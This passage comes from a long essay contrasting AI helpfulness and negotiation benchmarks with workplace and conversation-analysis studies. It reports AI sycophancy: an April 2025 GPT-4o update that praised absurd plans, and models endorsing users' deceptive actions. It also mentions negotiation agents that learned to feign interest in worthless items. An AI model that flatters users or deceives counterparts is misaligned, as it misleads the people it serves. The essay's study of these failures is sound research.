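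Much of this work took ingenuity but wasn't social. An AI system with access to the files could notice a missing page and check the tax. R's help was instrumental, since K might have found the page alone, and his joke about not liking what she had found was probably incidental. Suchman would hesitate to call the joke incidental, because the pair's running comments also helped them follow what each other was finding. The office's duty to outsiders was the constitutive element. Auditors could ask to see the files at any time, and an office that paid the right amounts but couldn't show why would not have done its accounting.

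### What the photocopier could detect

Suchman's best-known study, *Plans and Situated Actions* (a 1985 report that became a book in 1987), is about people trying to use a photocopier. Users had complained that a Xerox machine was too complicated, which puzzled its designers. The company's researchers built a help system that displayed instructions step by step, and Suchman filmed people using it for the first time. Some worked in pairs, so they naturally told each other what they thought was going on.

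She transcribed the films in four columns. The first contained everything the users said and did that the machine could not detect. The second contained the few actions it could detect, such as closing a lid or pressing a button. The third contained what the machine displayed or did, and the fourth contained the designer's reason for it. Only the second and third columns recorded things available to both the user and the machine.

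The help system kept no history of what users had done. Whenever the machine's state changed, it started at the last step of the job and worked backwards through the requirements until it found one the user had not met. It then displayed the instruction for that step. This often worked well. When one pair repeated a job with the original still in place, the machine skipped the instructions they had already followed and went straight to "Press the Start button", as one of them had predicted.

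Earlier, the same pair had trouble copying a bound journal. To copy it, they had to lift a large hinged unit called the Bound Document Aid, lay the journal on the glass underneath, and slide a smaller "document cover" over it. The table shows how their misunderstanding unfolded, using Suchman's columns.

| Users: not detectable by the machine | Users: detectable | Machine: visible to users | Designer's reason |
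|---|---|---|---|
| They read the instruction aloud and decide that "document cover" means the whole hinged unit. One objects that the instruction was to slide it left. | None yet | Instruction to slide the document cover over the original | The original needs covering |
| One of them pushes the unit down. | The unit closes | Instruction to lift the unit | Nobody can copy a bound document with the unit shut |
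| One concludes that they must have done the step correctly. The other admits that she "just banged it down". | Nothing | The same instruction | The unit is still shut |
| They reread the instruction and decide to do it again. | The unit opens | Instruction to slide the document cover | The original needs covering |
| They look more closely and find the real cover. | The document cover closes | Instruction to press Start | Every requirement is met |

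The designer meant the second display as a return to an earlier step, but the users took it for the next step and so thought they had been right. Suchman attributed this to expectations people bring from conversation. If an instructor moves on, the listener assumes that the last action was fine. If the instructor falls silent, the listener assumes that something is still missing, and if she repeats herself, that the action needs to be redone or corrected. Instructors don't normally respond to a mistake by silently going back two steps.

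The same mix-up occurs on at least three of the tapes. Another pair decided that the machine would make the copy by itself, and waited. When nothing happened, they guessed that their document was crooked, though the machine could not detect how it lay on the glass. A person standing beside them would have said "no, the other cover" and cleared up the confusion in seconds.

This kind of repair was only a means of getting copies, and a better label might have worked just as well. Suchman granted that it was easy to imagine an extra check that would catch a similar misunderstanding. But someone has to foresee each mistake to design a check for it, while an observer can hear what the users think they are doing. Suchman also cited Burke's experiments, in which instructors explained how to assemble a toy water pump. Whether they spoke or wrote mattered less than whether the learner could respond.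 Instructors who got no response tended to explain too much, apparently to head off every possible problem. Instructors who worked face to face began with very little and watched to see whether it was enough.

Garfinkel had earlier found that people can sustain a conversation with almost no help from the other party. In an experiment that Suchman describes, students asked yes-or-no questions about a personal problem, believing that a counsellor in another room was answering. The answers were random, but the students found consistent advice in them. When two answers clashed, some students supposed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime. Feeling understood is therefore weak evidence that the other party understood anything.

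A grader who receives only the deliverable is in much the same position as the photocopier. Suchman made a related point about researchers, using the example of a shopping list. The list specifies what should end up in the basket, but not how people find things or choose between brands. A researcher whose form has room only for outcomes will not record how people reached them.

Not every machine has the photocopier's limits. A current AI assistant with a microphone and a camera could detect much of what Suchman had to put in her first column, if the people running the test let it use them.

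### Working within earshot

Staff on the London Underground used what they overheard so routinely that they seldom had to tell each other things directly. Heath and Luff (1992), in *Collaboration and control*, studied the Bakerloo line control room. A line controller managed the trains and spoke to drivers, while an information assistant beside him made announcements to passengers. Both could see a long wall diagram showing where the trains were.

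An organization chart would give the controller and the assistant separate tasks. Heath and Luff later observed in *Team work* (2009) that formal models of teams consist of roles, responsibilities and task specifications, which software designers can build into a system. Such models leave out how one task contributes to the other. When the controller radioed a driver to wait at a station, the assistant could hear the call and start preparing an announcement before the call ended. In an earlier paper, *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design* (1991), Heath and Luff called this "surreptitious monitoring" because the assistant could follow the controller's work without appearing to.

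The controller, for his part, made his work easy to overhear. While changing the timetable after a disruption, he might talk through the changes aloud without addressing anyone. He was fitting his talk to his listener, which conversation analysts call recipient design. A question to the assistant would have called for an answer, the second half of what they call an adjacency pair, and she would have had to stop what she was doing to give it. Talking aloud gave her the information and let her carry on with a telephone call.

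The assistant's listening, though skilful, was a means of keeping passengers informed. If one program both controlled the trains and made the announcements, it would not need to overhear anyone, and passengers might be just as well informed. But a program that replaced only the assistant would need a way to get the information she picked up by overhearing the controller. A test that gave the program a finished list of delays would not reveal this need, because someone would already have gathered that information by listening.

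### When software had to record the work

British printers also worked by watching and listening, until a customer required them to record their work as separate steps. In *Workflow From Within and Without*, Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995) studied three print shops that a company they call Establishment Printers ran inside a government department. The contract required the company to install software, which they call PF2, to track each job on the shop floor so that the department could check at monthly meetings what it was paying for.

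The printers mainly tried to keep work moving evenly, so that no person or machine was overloaded while others stood idle. They usually sorted jobs by delivery date but often did them in a different order. An operator might look through her tray for a long, simple job, start it on a digital machine, and scan the next few documents while it ran. Staff started some regular orders before the paperwork arrived, which they called "jumping the gun". They could tell by the sound of a machine that its paper was running out, and whoever was nearest refilled it. At one site, a window connected the shop floor with the counter where a woman named Mary served customers. Her colleagues gave her simple jobs that she could drop when a customer came in. If the shop floor got busy, a colleague could look at her through the window and pass her more work if she nodded.

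PF2 could not record much of this. Operators could not log work on a job until it had a number, so work started before then could not be recorded. Each operator could log only one process at a time, so scanning done during a long print run went unrecorded, although the company wanted to bill for it. PF2 also assigned each process to a single operator, so a colleague who took over a machine at lunchtime had to log the job as the first operator, and the record did not show the first operator's lunch break. Logging could take several minutes for a job with unusual materials, and a job of two copies took about as long to log as one of twenty thousand.

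The printers could go on working in ways that PF2's grammar of action did not allow, unlike the drivers on Agre's toll motorway, but they had to account for the difference. The London staff used workarounds built into the software. One pooled several small jobs and divided the materials equally among them, so a job printed entirely on white paper might be recorded as using 0.09 sheets of blue. The two northern sites stopped using the shop-floor terminals. Operators wrote notes on paper while they worked, and an administrator typed them in at the end of the day or the next morning. The department still got its reports, but the managers lost the up-to-the-minute view that the software was meant to provide.

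The London staff tried to use the PF2 software as intended. According to Bowers and colleagues, they had worked overtime every week since the contract began, and in six months had cleared their trays during the working day only once, after the software had been out of action for three days. This suggests that using the software as intended added heavily to their work, but doesn't prove it. The software arrived with the new contract, so some of the overtime may have had other causes, and three days without it is very little evidence.

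The nod to Mary was instrumental. It was a way of sharing out work, and a good scheduling program might have done that better. Bowers and colleagues did not compare the printers' methods with any alternative, so we can't tell how efficient they were. The department's right to an account of each job was constitutive, because the company had promised both to print and to show how it had done so. The conflict was therefore partly between two relationships, since PF2 served the supplier's relationship with its customer at the expense of cooperation among the printers. Bowers and colleagues allow that such software could be a reasonable choice if the company planned for the extra work and included it in its price.

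### Deleting the social

Critics thought AI researchers were making the same kind of omission when they built expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s. These programs were meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement by applying hand-written rules. A "knowledge engineer", usually a graduate student, interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules. The American sociologist Susan Leigh Star described computer scientists as "deleting the social", meaning that they put technical concerns first and left social ones out of their designs.

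The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did long fieldwork among these engineers and found that they also left things out when they described their own work. They thought of building systems as their real work and tended not to count much of what she saw them doing, such as going to meetings. They treated specialists' work in a similar way. According to Roy's summary of her findings in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, the engineers interviewed specialists but did not watch them work, based most systems on a single specialist whom they took to represent the whole field, and assumed that all the useful knowledge was in that person's head. Such an interview could easily miss what K did about the missing page, because if asked how she processed invoices, she would probably have described the official procedure.

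Forsythe connected these omissions with a familiar weakness of expert systems, which their builders called the "knowledge cliff". A system might give excellent answers within its field but fail abruptly on a case just outside it, where a human specialist would fall back on general knowledge. The builders regarded this as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought their own unspoken assumptions about knowledge were partly to blame.

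Forsythe's fieldwork is better evidence of what engineers failed to ask than of whether these omissions made their systems fail abruptly. Testing that would have required building a similar system from observations of specialists at work and seeing whether it failed more gently. Roy accepts that the omissions were serious but objects that Forsythe's informants were a narrow group. They worked with a format that could hold only rules, so they unsurprisingly thought of knowledge as rules, and other AI researchers already recognized that any way of representing knowledge leaves something out. Fleck also published a response to Forsythe, *Knowing Engineers?*, and she replied.

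Large language models have weakened the diagnosis in one respect. Their developers don't have to interview a specialist for every rule, because the models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people explain things, complain and make excuses. From this text they have picked up much of the everyday knowledge that the knowledge engineers never asked about. That knowledge helps with instrumental elements, such as guessing what a vague note means. It helps less with constitutive ones, because a model that knows how auditors think is still not answerable to an auditor.

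In *The Structure of Ill-Structured Solutions*, a chapter first published in 1989, Star (2015) also proposed replacing the Turing test with a "Durkheim test". In the test that Alan Turing suggested in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Star's test is named after the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who argued that a society is more than the sum of its members. A community helps to design a system, decides whether to accept it, uses it in real work and modifies it. The test judges the system's intelligence by how useful it is to the community, including members who see the work differently.

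PF2 would be a hard case for this test. The printers used it only because the contract required them to. They adapted to it, but this meant overtime in London and extra typing in the north. The department received the reports it wanted. Whether PF2 served the community depends on whether we ask the printers, their employer or the customer, and Star's criterion gives us no way to weigh their answers. The Durkheim test would also be a poor way to rank AI models. Each trial would take months, and a community that had spent those months with one model would have changed its habits before it tried the next. The test is better suited to an organization deciding whether to keep a system it already has.

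### What a few cases can establish

Each of these studies covers one workplace or a handful of them, and the researchers clearly liked the people they watched. A sceptic could say, with some truth, that they picked cases in which the official description was bound to fail, and then admired whatever the staff did instead. Suchman deliberately chose copying tasks that had already given new users trouble, and people who had never used the help system, so her tapes can't be used to estimate how often users in general got lost. A researcher who sets out to find good reasons for bad records will probably find some. Staff claims that their own way of working is the efficient one also need to be checked.

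The researchers were not opponents of office technology. Suchman worked for Xerox and Button for its affiliate Rank Xerox, which also paid for part of the research in *Collaboration and control*. Fikes and Henderson (1980), AI researchers in the same Xerox laboratory as Suchman, had reached a similar view. They argued that carrying out an office procedure is "different in kind" from what computer scientists mean by executing one, because deciding what to do often takes planning and problem solving. This is not independent confirmation, since Suchman thanks both for helping her understand system design. The control-room research has somewhat broader support. *Control Rooms*, a retrospective account, describes how a team at Lancaster University studied air traffic control while Heath and Luff were studying the Underground.

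Recordings also let readers check a researcher's interpretation. Suchman published long stretches of transcript, so a reader who doubts her interpretation of K and R can see what they said and propose another. The studies of Garfinkel's folders and the print shop are harder to check because readers have to rely more on the researchers' descriptions.

A single case can refute a general claim. For example, a designer who assumes that each printing process has one operator is wrong if someone else takes over during a lunch break. But a few workplaces, like a few recorded conversations, cannot show how common a practice is or how much difference it makes.

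We can tell whether an element is constitutive by looking at what the people involved accept as having done the job. One well-documented case can be strong evidence, because an auditor who rejects an unexplained payment, for example, is applying a standard that holds for other payments too. An instrumental claim is about cause and effect, so it needs a comparison. Burke's water pump experiments provide one. Most of the workplace studies don't, so they are better at identifying what a test has left out than at predicting how much a score would change if someone put it back.

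The details are also dated. The controller's voice and Mary's window were useful because people worked in the same building. A team that coordinates through written messages today leaves a record that an AI system could read, but the messages may omit what its members settle by telephone. Researchers would have to record such a team at work to find out whether the messages leave anything out.

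## Helpfulness: a rated answer and help between people

When the supervisor in Suchman's accounts office helped K with her overdue invoice, both of them could tell whether the help was working, because K either found the missing page or went on searching. Developers of AI assistants usually measure helpfulness before anyone can see whether the help worked, by showing someone a prompt and two replies and asking which reply is better.

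### From votes to a ranking

Suppose the prompt is "How do I ask my landlord to fix the boiler?" Two models each write a reply, and a rater picks one without knowing which model wrote it. The rater may be a paid worker following guidelines or another language model. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that has ranked models this way since 2023, the rater is the visitor who typed the prompt.

To turn thousands of votes into a ranking, testers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each AI model a single number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

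P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Fitting the formula means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. With two models, if A wins 64 votes out of 100, then a − b = ln(64/36), or about 0.58. Many leaderboards multiply the result by about 174 to get a scale like the one used for chess players, on which A leads by 100 points. With more models, we can also use the formula to compare two that were never paired, through the opponents they have in common.

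A single score can hide how results differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose that 70 of the 100 prompts were clear and 30 were vague, and that A always answered at once while B asked a question whenever a prompt was vague. A might win on 54 of the clear prompts and 10 of the vague ones. It would then have 64 wins and the same 100-point lead, although raters preferred B on two-thirds of the vague prompts. Separate rankings for different kinds of prompt would show this, but only if somebody had sorted the prompts by how vague they were.

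Developers also use the same formula in training. They fit a "reward model" that gives higher scores to the replies raters chose, then adjust the assistant until its replies score highly. The assistant can therefore pick up the raters' habits.

When a tenant asks a chatbot how to get his landlord to fix a broken boiler, a paid rater can judge whether the letter it suggests is clear and polite. But she doesn't know that the tenant has already written twice, or that the landlord is his uncle, and she can't ask him. On Chatbot Arena, the tenant votes on the answer himself and can continue the conversation first, but he still votes before the landlord has read the letter.

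### Good advice, badly received

Sound advice can fail to help. Jefferson and Lee (1981), in *The rejection of advice*, studied conversations in which people told someone about a trouble and routinely resisted the advice they got in return. Holmes, Toerien and Jackson (2017), in *The interactional bind of "Just [do X]"*, summarize Jefferson and Lee's explanation. A person telling a trouble is entitled to have the listener attend to her and what she has been through. If she accepts advice, she becomes a client, and the conversation becomes a "service encounter" about a problem to be solved. Rejecting the advice lets her continue telling her trouble.

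Holmes and colleagues analyse a telephone call in which Katharine tells her friend Jenny that her score in the law school admission test is "very bad". Jenny asks whether another student has his score yet, then whether Katharine will take the test again. Katharine says no, and that she had been hysterical but has stopped crying. Jenny asks why she doesn't try again, and Katharine says she doesn't know if she could put herself through it again. Later Jenny suggests that she "just" study differently this time. The word "just" makes the solution sound easy, which makes the trouble sound small and implies that Katharine ought to have thought of the solution herself.

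Retaking the test was a reasonable suggestion. If Katharine had typed her news to an assistant, a rater might well have preferred a reply with a study plan, even though she hadn't asked for one. Models can also write sympathetic replies, which raters often score highly for empathy, but a rater who sees only her message has to guess which kind of reply she wanted.

Holmes and colleagues searched 473 recorded interactions and found only a small collection of these "just" suggestions, so they make no claim about how common the pattern is. Shaw and Hepburn found a related difficulty in calls between mothers and their adult daughters (*Managing the moral implications of advice in informal interaction*, 2013). Taking advice implied that the daughter knew less than her mother and perhaps that she was at fault.

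People may avoid asking professionals for advice. *Dilemmas of advice* (Heritage and Sefi, 1992) studied British health visitors, the nurses who visit new mothers at home. According to *"Doing being a good parent" in the pediatric clinic* (Ranzani, 2024), the mothers initiated only 7 of the advice sequences (10%), and the health visitors initiated the rest. When mothers did ask, they mostly proposed something and asked the nurse to confirm it.

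Heritage and Sefi distinguished three ways of receiving the advice. A mother could treat it as news ("oh right"), merely acknowledge it with an "mm hm", or reply that she knew it or did it already. Mothers gave one of the last two responses to most of the advice that the nurses volunteered. Heritage and Sefi thought the mothers were afraid of seeming incompetent to someone with official authority to judge them. Heritage later wrote in *Advice giving* that the advice on these visits could cause tension between mother and nurse.

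Parents are not always so reluctant. Ranzani recorded 23 routine visits to paediatricians in Italy and found that parents had asked for 78 of the 145 pieces of advice, or 54%. She suggests that the culture may have changed, but the setting was also different, since the Italian parents were at a clinic for a check-up rather than at home.

These findings point to both an advantage and a disadvantage of AI help. A mother who would not ask a nurse whether she is holding the baby wrongly can ask a chatbot at three in the morning without any official thinking less of her. A test that begins with a written prompt does not measure this benefit. But a health visitor can notice that a mother is exhausted even if she asks nothing, while a chatbot can't notice this if she never opens it.

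The wording of a request also shows how the asker sees it. In *Contingency and Action* (2008), the conversation analysts Traci Curl and Paul Drew compared requests in everyday telephone calls with requests to a doctor's out-of-hours service. Callers who said "could you" treated the request as one they were entitled to make and the other person could easily grant. Callers who said "I wonder if" allowed that there might be obstacles they didn't know about, or that they might have no right to ask. A prompt can preserve this wording, so a rater can see that "I wonder if it's silly to worry about this rash" comes from someone who half expects to be told off. But many test prompts are bare commands ("Write a story"), which few people would address to a colleague and which don't show the rater how the asker sees the request.

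### Something else, or anything else

These studies describe how people receive help, but they don't measure what would have happened if the helper had spoken differently. Heritage, Robinson, Elliott and colleagues (2007) tested this in an experiment, reported in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*. Patients often bring more than one concern to a doctor and leave without raising them all. Textbooks recommended that doctors ask, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit ..." The researchers suspected that the word "any" was part of the problem. English speakers say "I don't have any pain" but not "I have any pain", so a question with "any" in it favours the answer "no".

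The study included twenty family doctors, half in Los Angeles County and half in a town in Pennsylvania, and 224 patients who had come about an acute problem. Before the visit, each patient listed their concerns in a survey. Each doctor first saw four patients as usual. For later patients, the researchers randomly assigned each doctor to follow the patient's main concern with either the textbook question or the same question with "something else" in place of "anything else". They videotaped the visits and checked which of the listed concerns came up.

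*Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary of the trial for a general audience, reports that among patients who had come with several concerns, 90% said yes when asked about "something else" and 53% when asked about "anything else". In ordinary visits, 37% of such patients left with a nontrivial concern unmet. The "something" question multiplied the odds of this by 0.154, from about 0.59 (0.37/0.63) to about 0.09, which is a probability of 8%. This matches the 78% reduction that Heritage and colleagues reported. They could not statistically distinguish visits with the "anything" question from ordinary ones, and neither question made visits longer.

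Both questions are polite and clear, so a rater comparing them on paper would have little reason to prefer either. The textbooks recommended the one that did worse, and the difference appeared only in patients' replies.

The result did not carry over to Britain. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues recruited 21 general practitioners and 320 patients and found that the choice of word seemed to make no difference. In *The elicitation and management of multiple health concerns in GP consultations* (2019), Stuart, Leydon and colleagues coded 185 videos from the same project and again found no association.

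There are several possible reasons. Only nine of the 252 British patients with usable questionnaires left without raising everything they had planned to, so a better question could have helped very few of them. The wording also changed, to "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", which sounds rather odd in English. Leydon and colleagues, who included Heritage, designed their study only to find out whether a full trial was possible. They suggest that the timing of the question may matter more than the word. Heritage and Robinson (2011) later noted in *'Some' vs 'any' medical worries* that, as far as they knew, nobody had systematically studied this aspect of preference before their trial. The 78% figure is therefore good evidence that one word can matter where many concerns go unmet, but it gives little reason to think that one word usually matters.

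### How often models check

A doctor who asks about other concerns is making sure that she has the whole request. Dialogue researchers call this *grounding*, which means establishing that people understand each other well enough to go on. People do this by asking for clarification, following up, and acknowledging what they have heard ("I see").

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then compared how often the human and model messages contained any of three acts, including asking a follow-up question and asking for clarification. On average, the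 model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 28% of their turns and GPT-3.5 did in 11%. The supporters asked for clarification in 3% of their turns, and GPT-3.5 never did.

Part of the cause may lie in the ratings. In one dataset of preferences generated by a language model, questions appeared in 18.4% of the rejected replies but only 13.8% of the preferred ones. This alone doesn't prove that replies were rejected for asking questions, because they might have been worse in other ways. But when the researchers trained a small open model on these preferences, its choices about when to ask, clarify or acknowledge matched those of human helpers less and less. Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, similarly argue that training on feedback pushes models to answer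 at all costs. A clarifying question helps only after the user replies, and a rater who has to choose before then sees a reply without an answer.

Telling a model to ask more questions is not enough to make it ask them as people do. Given such an instruction, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional support turns. This was 50% more often than people did, and it often asked them at points where people had not.

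In a later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled the turns in logs of real ChatGPT and Bing Chat use and compared them with conversations in which a person played the assistant.

| Measure | AI assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User turns that correct the assistant | 18% | 3% |
| User turns that rephrase an earlier request | 5% | 4% |
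| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant turns that say more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |

The paper's abstract reports that models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but those humans were the models' users. Human assistants clarified just as rarely as the models did. Users corrected the human assistants far less often, so a shortage of clarifying questions can't fully explain the corrections the models received. Overlong answers may have contributed, and so may differences in the tasks. The human assistants helped crowd workers in an arranged exercise, while the chatbot users chose their own tasks, and the researchers warn against comparing the datasets directly.

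Misunderstandings also tended to continue. At the start of a conversation in the ChatGPT logs, a user's message had a 12% chance of being an attempt to fix a misunderstanding. Right after another such attempt, the chance was 30%.

The same team used these logs to build a benchmark called RIFTS, with 1,740 real opening prompts. They trained a small model to predict, from the opening prompt alone, how the user would respond to the reply in their next message, and selected prompts where its prediction was confident and correct. An assistant passes an item if it asks the appropriate kind of question where users tended to run into trouble or want more, and simply answers where they didn't. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, while guessing would have scored 33%. They scored 96% on prompts that needed only an answer and 2% on all the others.

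The average therefore depends almost entirely on the mix of prompts. If a share p of them need only an answer, the expected score is roughly 0.96p + 0.02(1 − p). If p were 0.9, the same models would score 87%.

RIFTS is unusual because it bases its standard on what users did next, which is also how conversation analysts check their own interpretations. But it applies the standard harshly. It classifies "What causes tailbone pain?" as a prompt that needs clarification, so a model that lists the common causes and explains when to see a doctor gets no credit, though many people would be content with that answer. The researchers also showed that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, could reach 54% if a predictor was used to decide when it should ask for clarification. This result is less impressive than it looks, because a predictor of the same kind had been used to help select the test items.

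Models can ask questions. In *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction*, Maitra, French and von der Wense (2025) had two older open models play a stranger on the telephone and continue recorded calls. Yes-or-no questions made up 27% and 29% of the models' turns, compared with 18% of the people's. Acknowledgements such as "uh-huh" made up 14% and 12% of the models' turns and 12% of the people's, although Maitra and colleagues write that the models underuse them. Since these models asked more yes-or-no questions than people did when playing someone making conversation, assistants' reluctance to ask questions probably comes partly from how developers train them to be assistants.

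### When the request arrives in pieces

An assistant that doesn't ask questions can still do well if it revises its answer when the user adds something. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one school problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and supplies the facts one turn at a time. A language model simulated the user and chose which fact to mention next. As a control, the researchers also gave models all the pieces at once in a list, to check whether the splitting itself had lost information.

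They tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance was 90% when the model received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. The abstract gives the average drop as 39%, which is larger than these two averages imply. Each model's best attempts got only a little worse, but its results became much less consistent across attempts. Models guessed missing details, offered a complete solution too early, and then relied on it after the facts had changed. For example, a model that assumed no melting would tell Jay three hours. When the user mentions melting, the model should start again to reach the right answer, five hours.

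Laban and colleagues think models would do even worse in real conversations, because their simulated user always supplied all the information eventually and never strayed from the subject. But the simulation was harder than a real conversation in one way, because the user revealed at most one fact per turn. A model that sensibly asked for all the numbers would still have received only one, whereas a person would probably have typed all three. The researchers also didn't put people through the same conversations, so we don't know how much human performance would have dropped.

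The models in these studies are also several generations old. The strongest one Laban and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the percentages shouldn't be read as describing assistants at the end of 2026.

In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from 298 dialogues about topics such as illegal acts and moral dilemmas. Each user began mildly confused, then blamed others, challenged the assistant, and finally restated its position wearily. Mainstream chatbots generally stayed safe and polite, but they had difficulty combining sympathy with ethical guidance. Some moralized rigidly or repeated themselves, while others sympathized so much that they stopped objecting. Breakdowns became more likely as the users' emotions intensified.

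The simulated users followed this emotional schedule however well the assistant replied. A real person might have calmed down after a good reply and stopped at the second turn. The test therefore measures how well chatbots cope with someone who gets angrier whatever they say, but not how often they would have prevented the anger.

### When the user likes the wrong answer

So far the problem has been that the rater is not the person who needed help. But letting that person do the rating can also cause problems, such as sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them.

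On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd plans, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. In a post titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in the company's standard evaluations and in a small user trial. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

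Real users gave these ratings during real conversations. Their approval was genuine, but they had not yet acted on what they had been told.

People flatter each other as well. Agreement is usually what conversation analysts call the "preferred" response to what someone has just said, and disagreement, like refusal, tends to come late and softened. But if a friend tells you to resign and you later run out of money, he will still be around and you can ask him why he said it. A user's thumbs-up for the same advice from a model goes into the training data long before the user sees the result. Miehling and colleagues treat sycophancy partly as a failure of repair, since a model that goes along with a user's mistake leaves a misunderstanding uncorrected.

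In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

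The experiments measured intentions, so they don't show how many participants went on to apologize. They are strong evidence about the ratings, however. The participants had the problem themselves and knew the facts, but they still gave higher marks to the replies that made them less willing to mend the quarrel, and the people they had quarrelled with did not rate the replies.

### Where a rated answer is enough

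Many people don't want this attention. One RIFTS prompt asks how to convert one type of text string into another in the programming language Rust. The user needs a line of code, and it would be a nuisance if the assistant first asked what the program was for. Even when a request is vaguer, a quick answer can be a good way to learn what somebody wants. Colin's "Tuesday?" was a guess, and it worked because Ines could correct it in three words. A chatbot user can also correct a guess, if the first answer is short enough to check and the model drops it if it is wrong.

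Developers also don't have to train on single replies. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Shirley Wu and colleagues rewarded a model for how well a conversation was likely to turn out, which they estimated by simulating the turns that might follow each reply. In a study with 201 people, the resulting model raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. This kind of training can reward a clarifying question because it takes account of what comes after the question. Some testers have moved in the same direction. NC-Bench scores models on ordinary patterns of conversation, and an Oxford trial followed what members of the public did with a chatbot's medical advice.

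The criticism applies to a request when something the asker says or does next could change the verdict on the reply. Hardly anything could change it for the Rust prompt, because a programmer can run the code, and it works for one user as well as for another. The same is true of most translations, factual questions and sums. For these, a preference vote (or better, a check of the answer) measures nearly all the help the reply gives.

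Nobody can write a good resume for someone without knowing where they have worked, so an assistant asked to "write me a resume" needs the person's next message. The interaction missing from the benchmark matters here as a means to a better resume. A fair test would let the assistant ask questions and then score the finished resume. A model that does poorly when it has to guess might do well on this test.

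Replies to Katharine's news about her test score are harder to rate, because she hadn't asked for anything. Only she could show whether she wanted a plan or sympathy, and she did so by turning the plan down. A rater's choice between two replies would reflect the rater's own taste.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether he was right to shout at his sister. He can answer any questions the assistant asks and rate the reply himself, but his approval doesn't establish that the reply helped, because he may be responding to flattery. To find out whether it helped, a tester would have to ask both him and his sister some weeks later.

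## Negotiation: a scored deal and bargaining between people

A negotiation looks easier to score than advice, because it ends in something that both sides can see, such as a price or a signed contract. Economists describe a simple sale with two numbers. A *reservation price* is the worst price at which someone would still rather trade than walk away. Suppose Priya is selling a bicycle and will take no less than $60, while Ben will pay no more than $100. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no sale, and this range is the *bargaining zone*. Its width, $40, is the *surplus*, the gain that the sale creates and the price divides. If they settle at p = 75, then

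buyer's share = (100 − p) / (100 − 60) = 25/40 = 0.625

seller's share = (p − 60) / (100 − 60) = 15/40 = 0.375

The shares add up to 1 at every price, so whatever Ben gains on the price, Priya loses. They can do better together only if they have something else to trade. If delivering the bicycle would cost Priya $5, and Ben would pay $15 for delivery, the surplus would grow to $50. Negotiation researchers call a bargain over a fixed amount *distributive* and one with room for such gains *integrative*.

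Suppose Priya starts by asking for $90. Ben says, "The brake pads are worn through, and the shop wants $15 to replace them." Priya squeezes the lever and says, "Oh, you're right. $75, then."

Suppose Ben instead answers, "75, or I'll tell everyone in the building it's stolen." Priya is silent for a while, then says, "Fine. Take it."

Both sales get the same score. The price is 75 and the reservation prices have not changed, so Ben captures 25 of the 40 either way. But in the first sale, Priya lowered the price for a reason she had checked and accepted. That reason also binds Ben, because if he comes back the next day wanting money off for the brakes, she can tell him the price already includes that discount. In the second sale, she gave in to Ben, and she will now avoid him and may warn the neighbours about him.

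An economist could reasonably model the threat as lowering Priya's reservation price. If refusing would lead to a rumour that did her $20 worth of harm, she would now accept as little as $40. But tests of AI negotiators usually fix the reservation prices before anyone speaks, so somebody would have to read the conversation to find out that they needed adjusting.

### From hats and balls to a tournament

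Negotiation attracted AI researchers partly because it is simple to score. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Deal or No Deal?* that it demands complex skills "but success is easy to measure". In their game, two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, with the values adding up to 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between paid online workers and trained an agent to imitate them. They then improved it by letting it practise for points and by having it simulate how the conversation might continue before it chose its words. Some agents learned to feign interest in a worthless item to "concede" it later.

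The table gives average scores out of 10, counting failed negotiations as 0 except in the last column.

| Agent | Score against the imitation agent | Score against people | Talks with people that ended in a deal | Score in those deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Practised for points | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Planned ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
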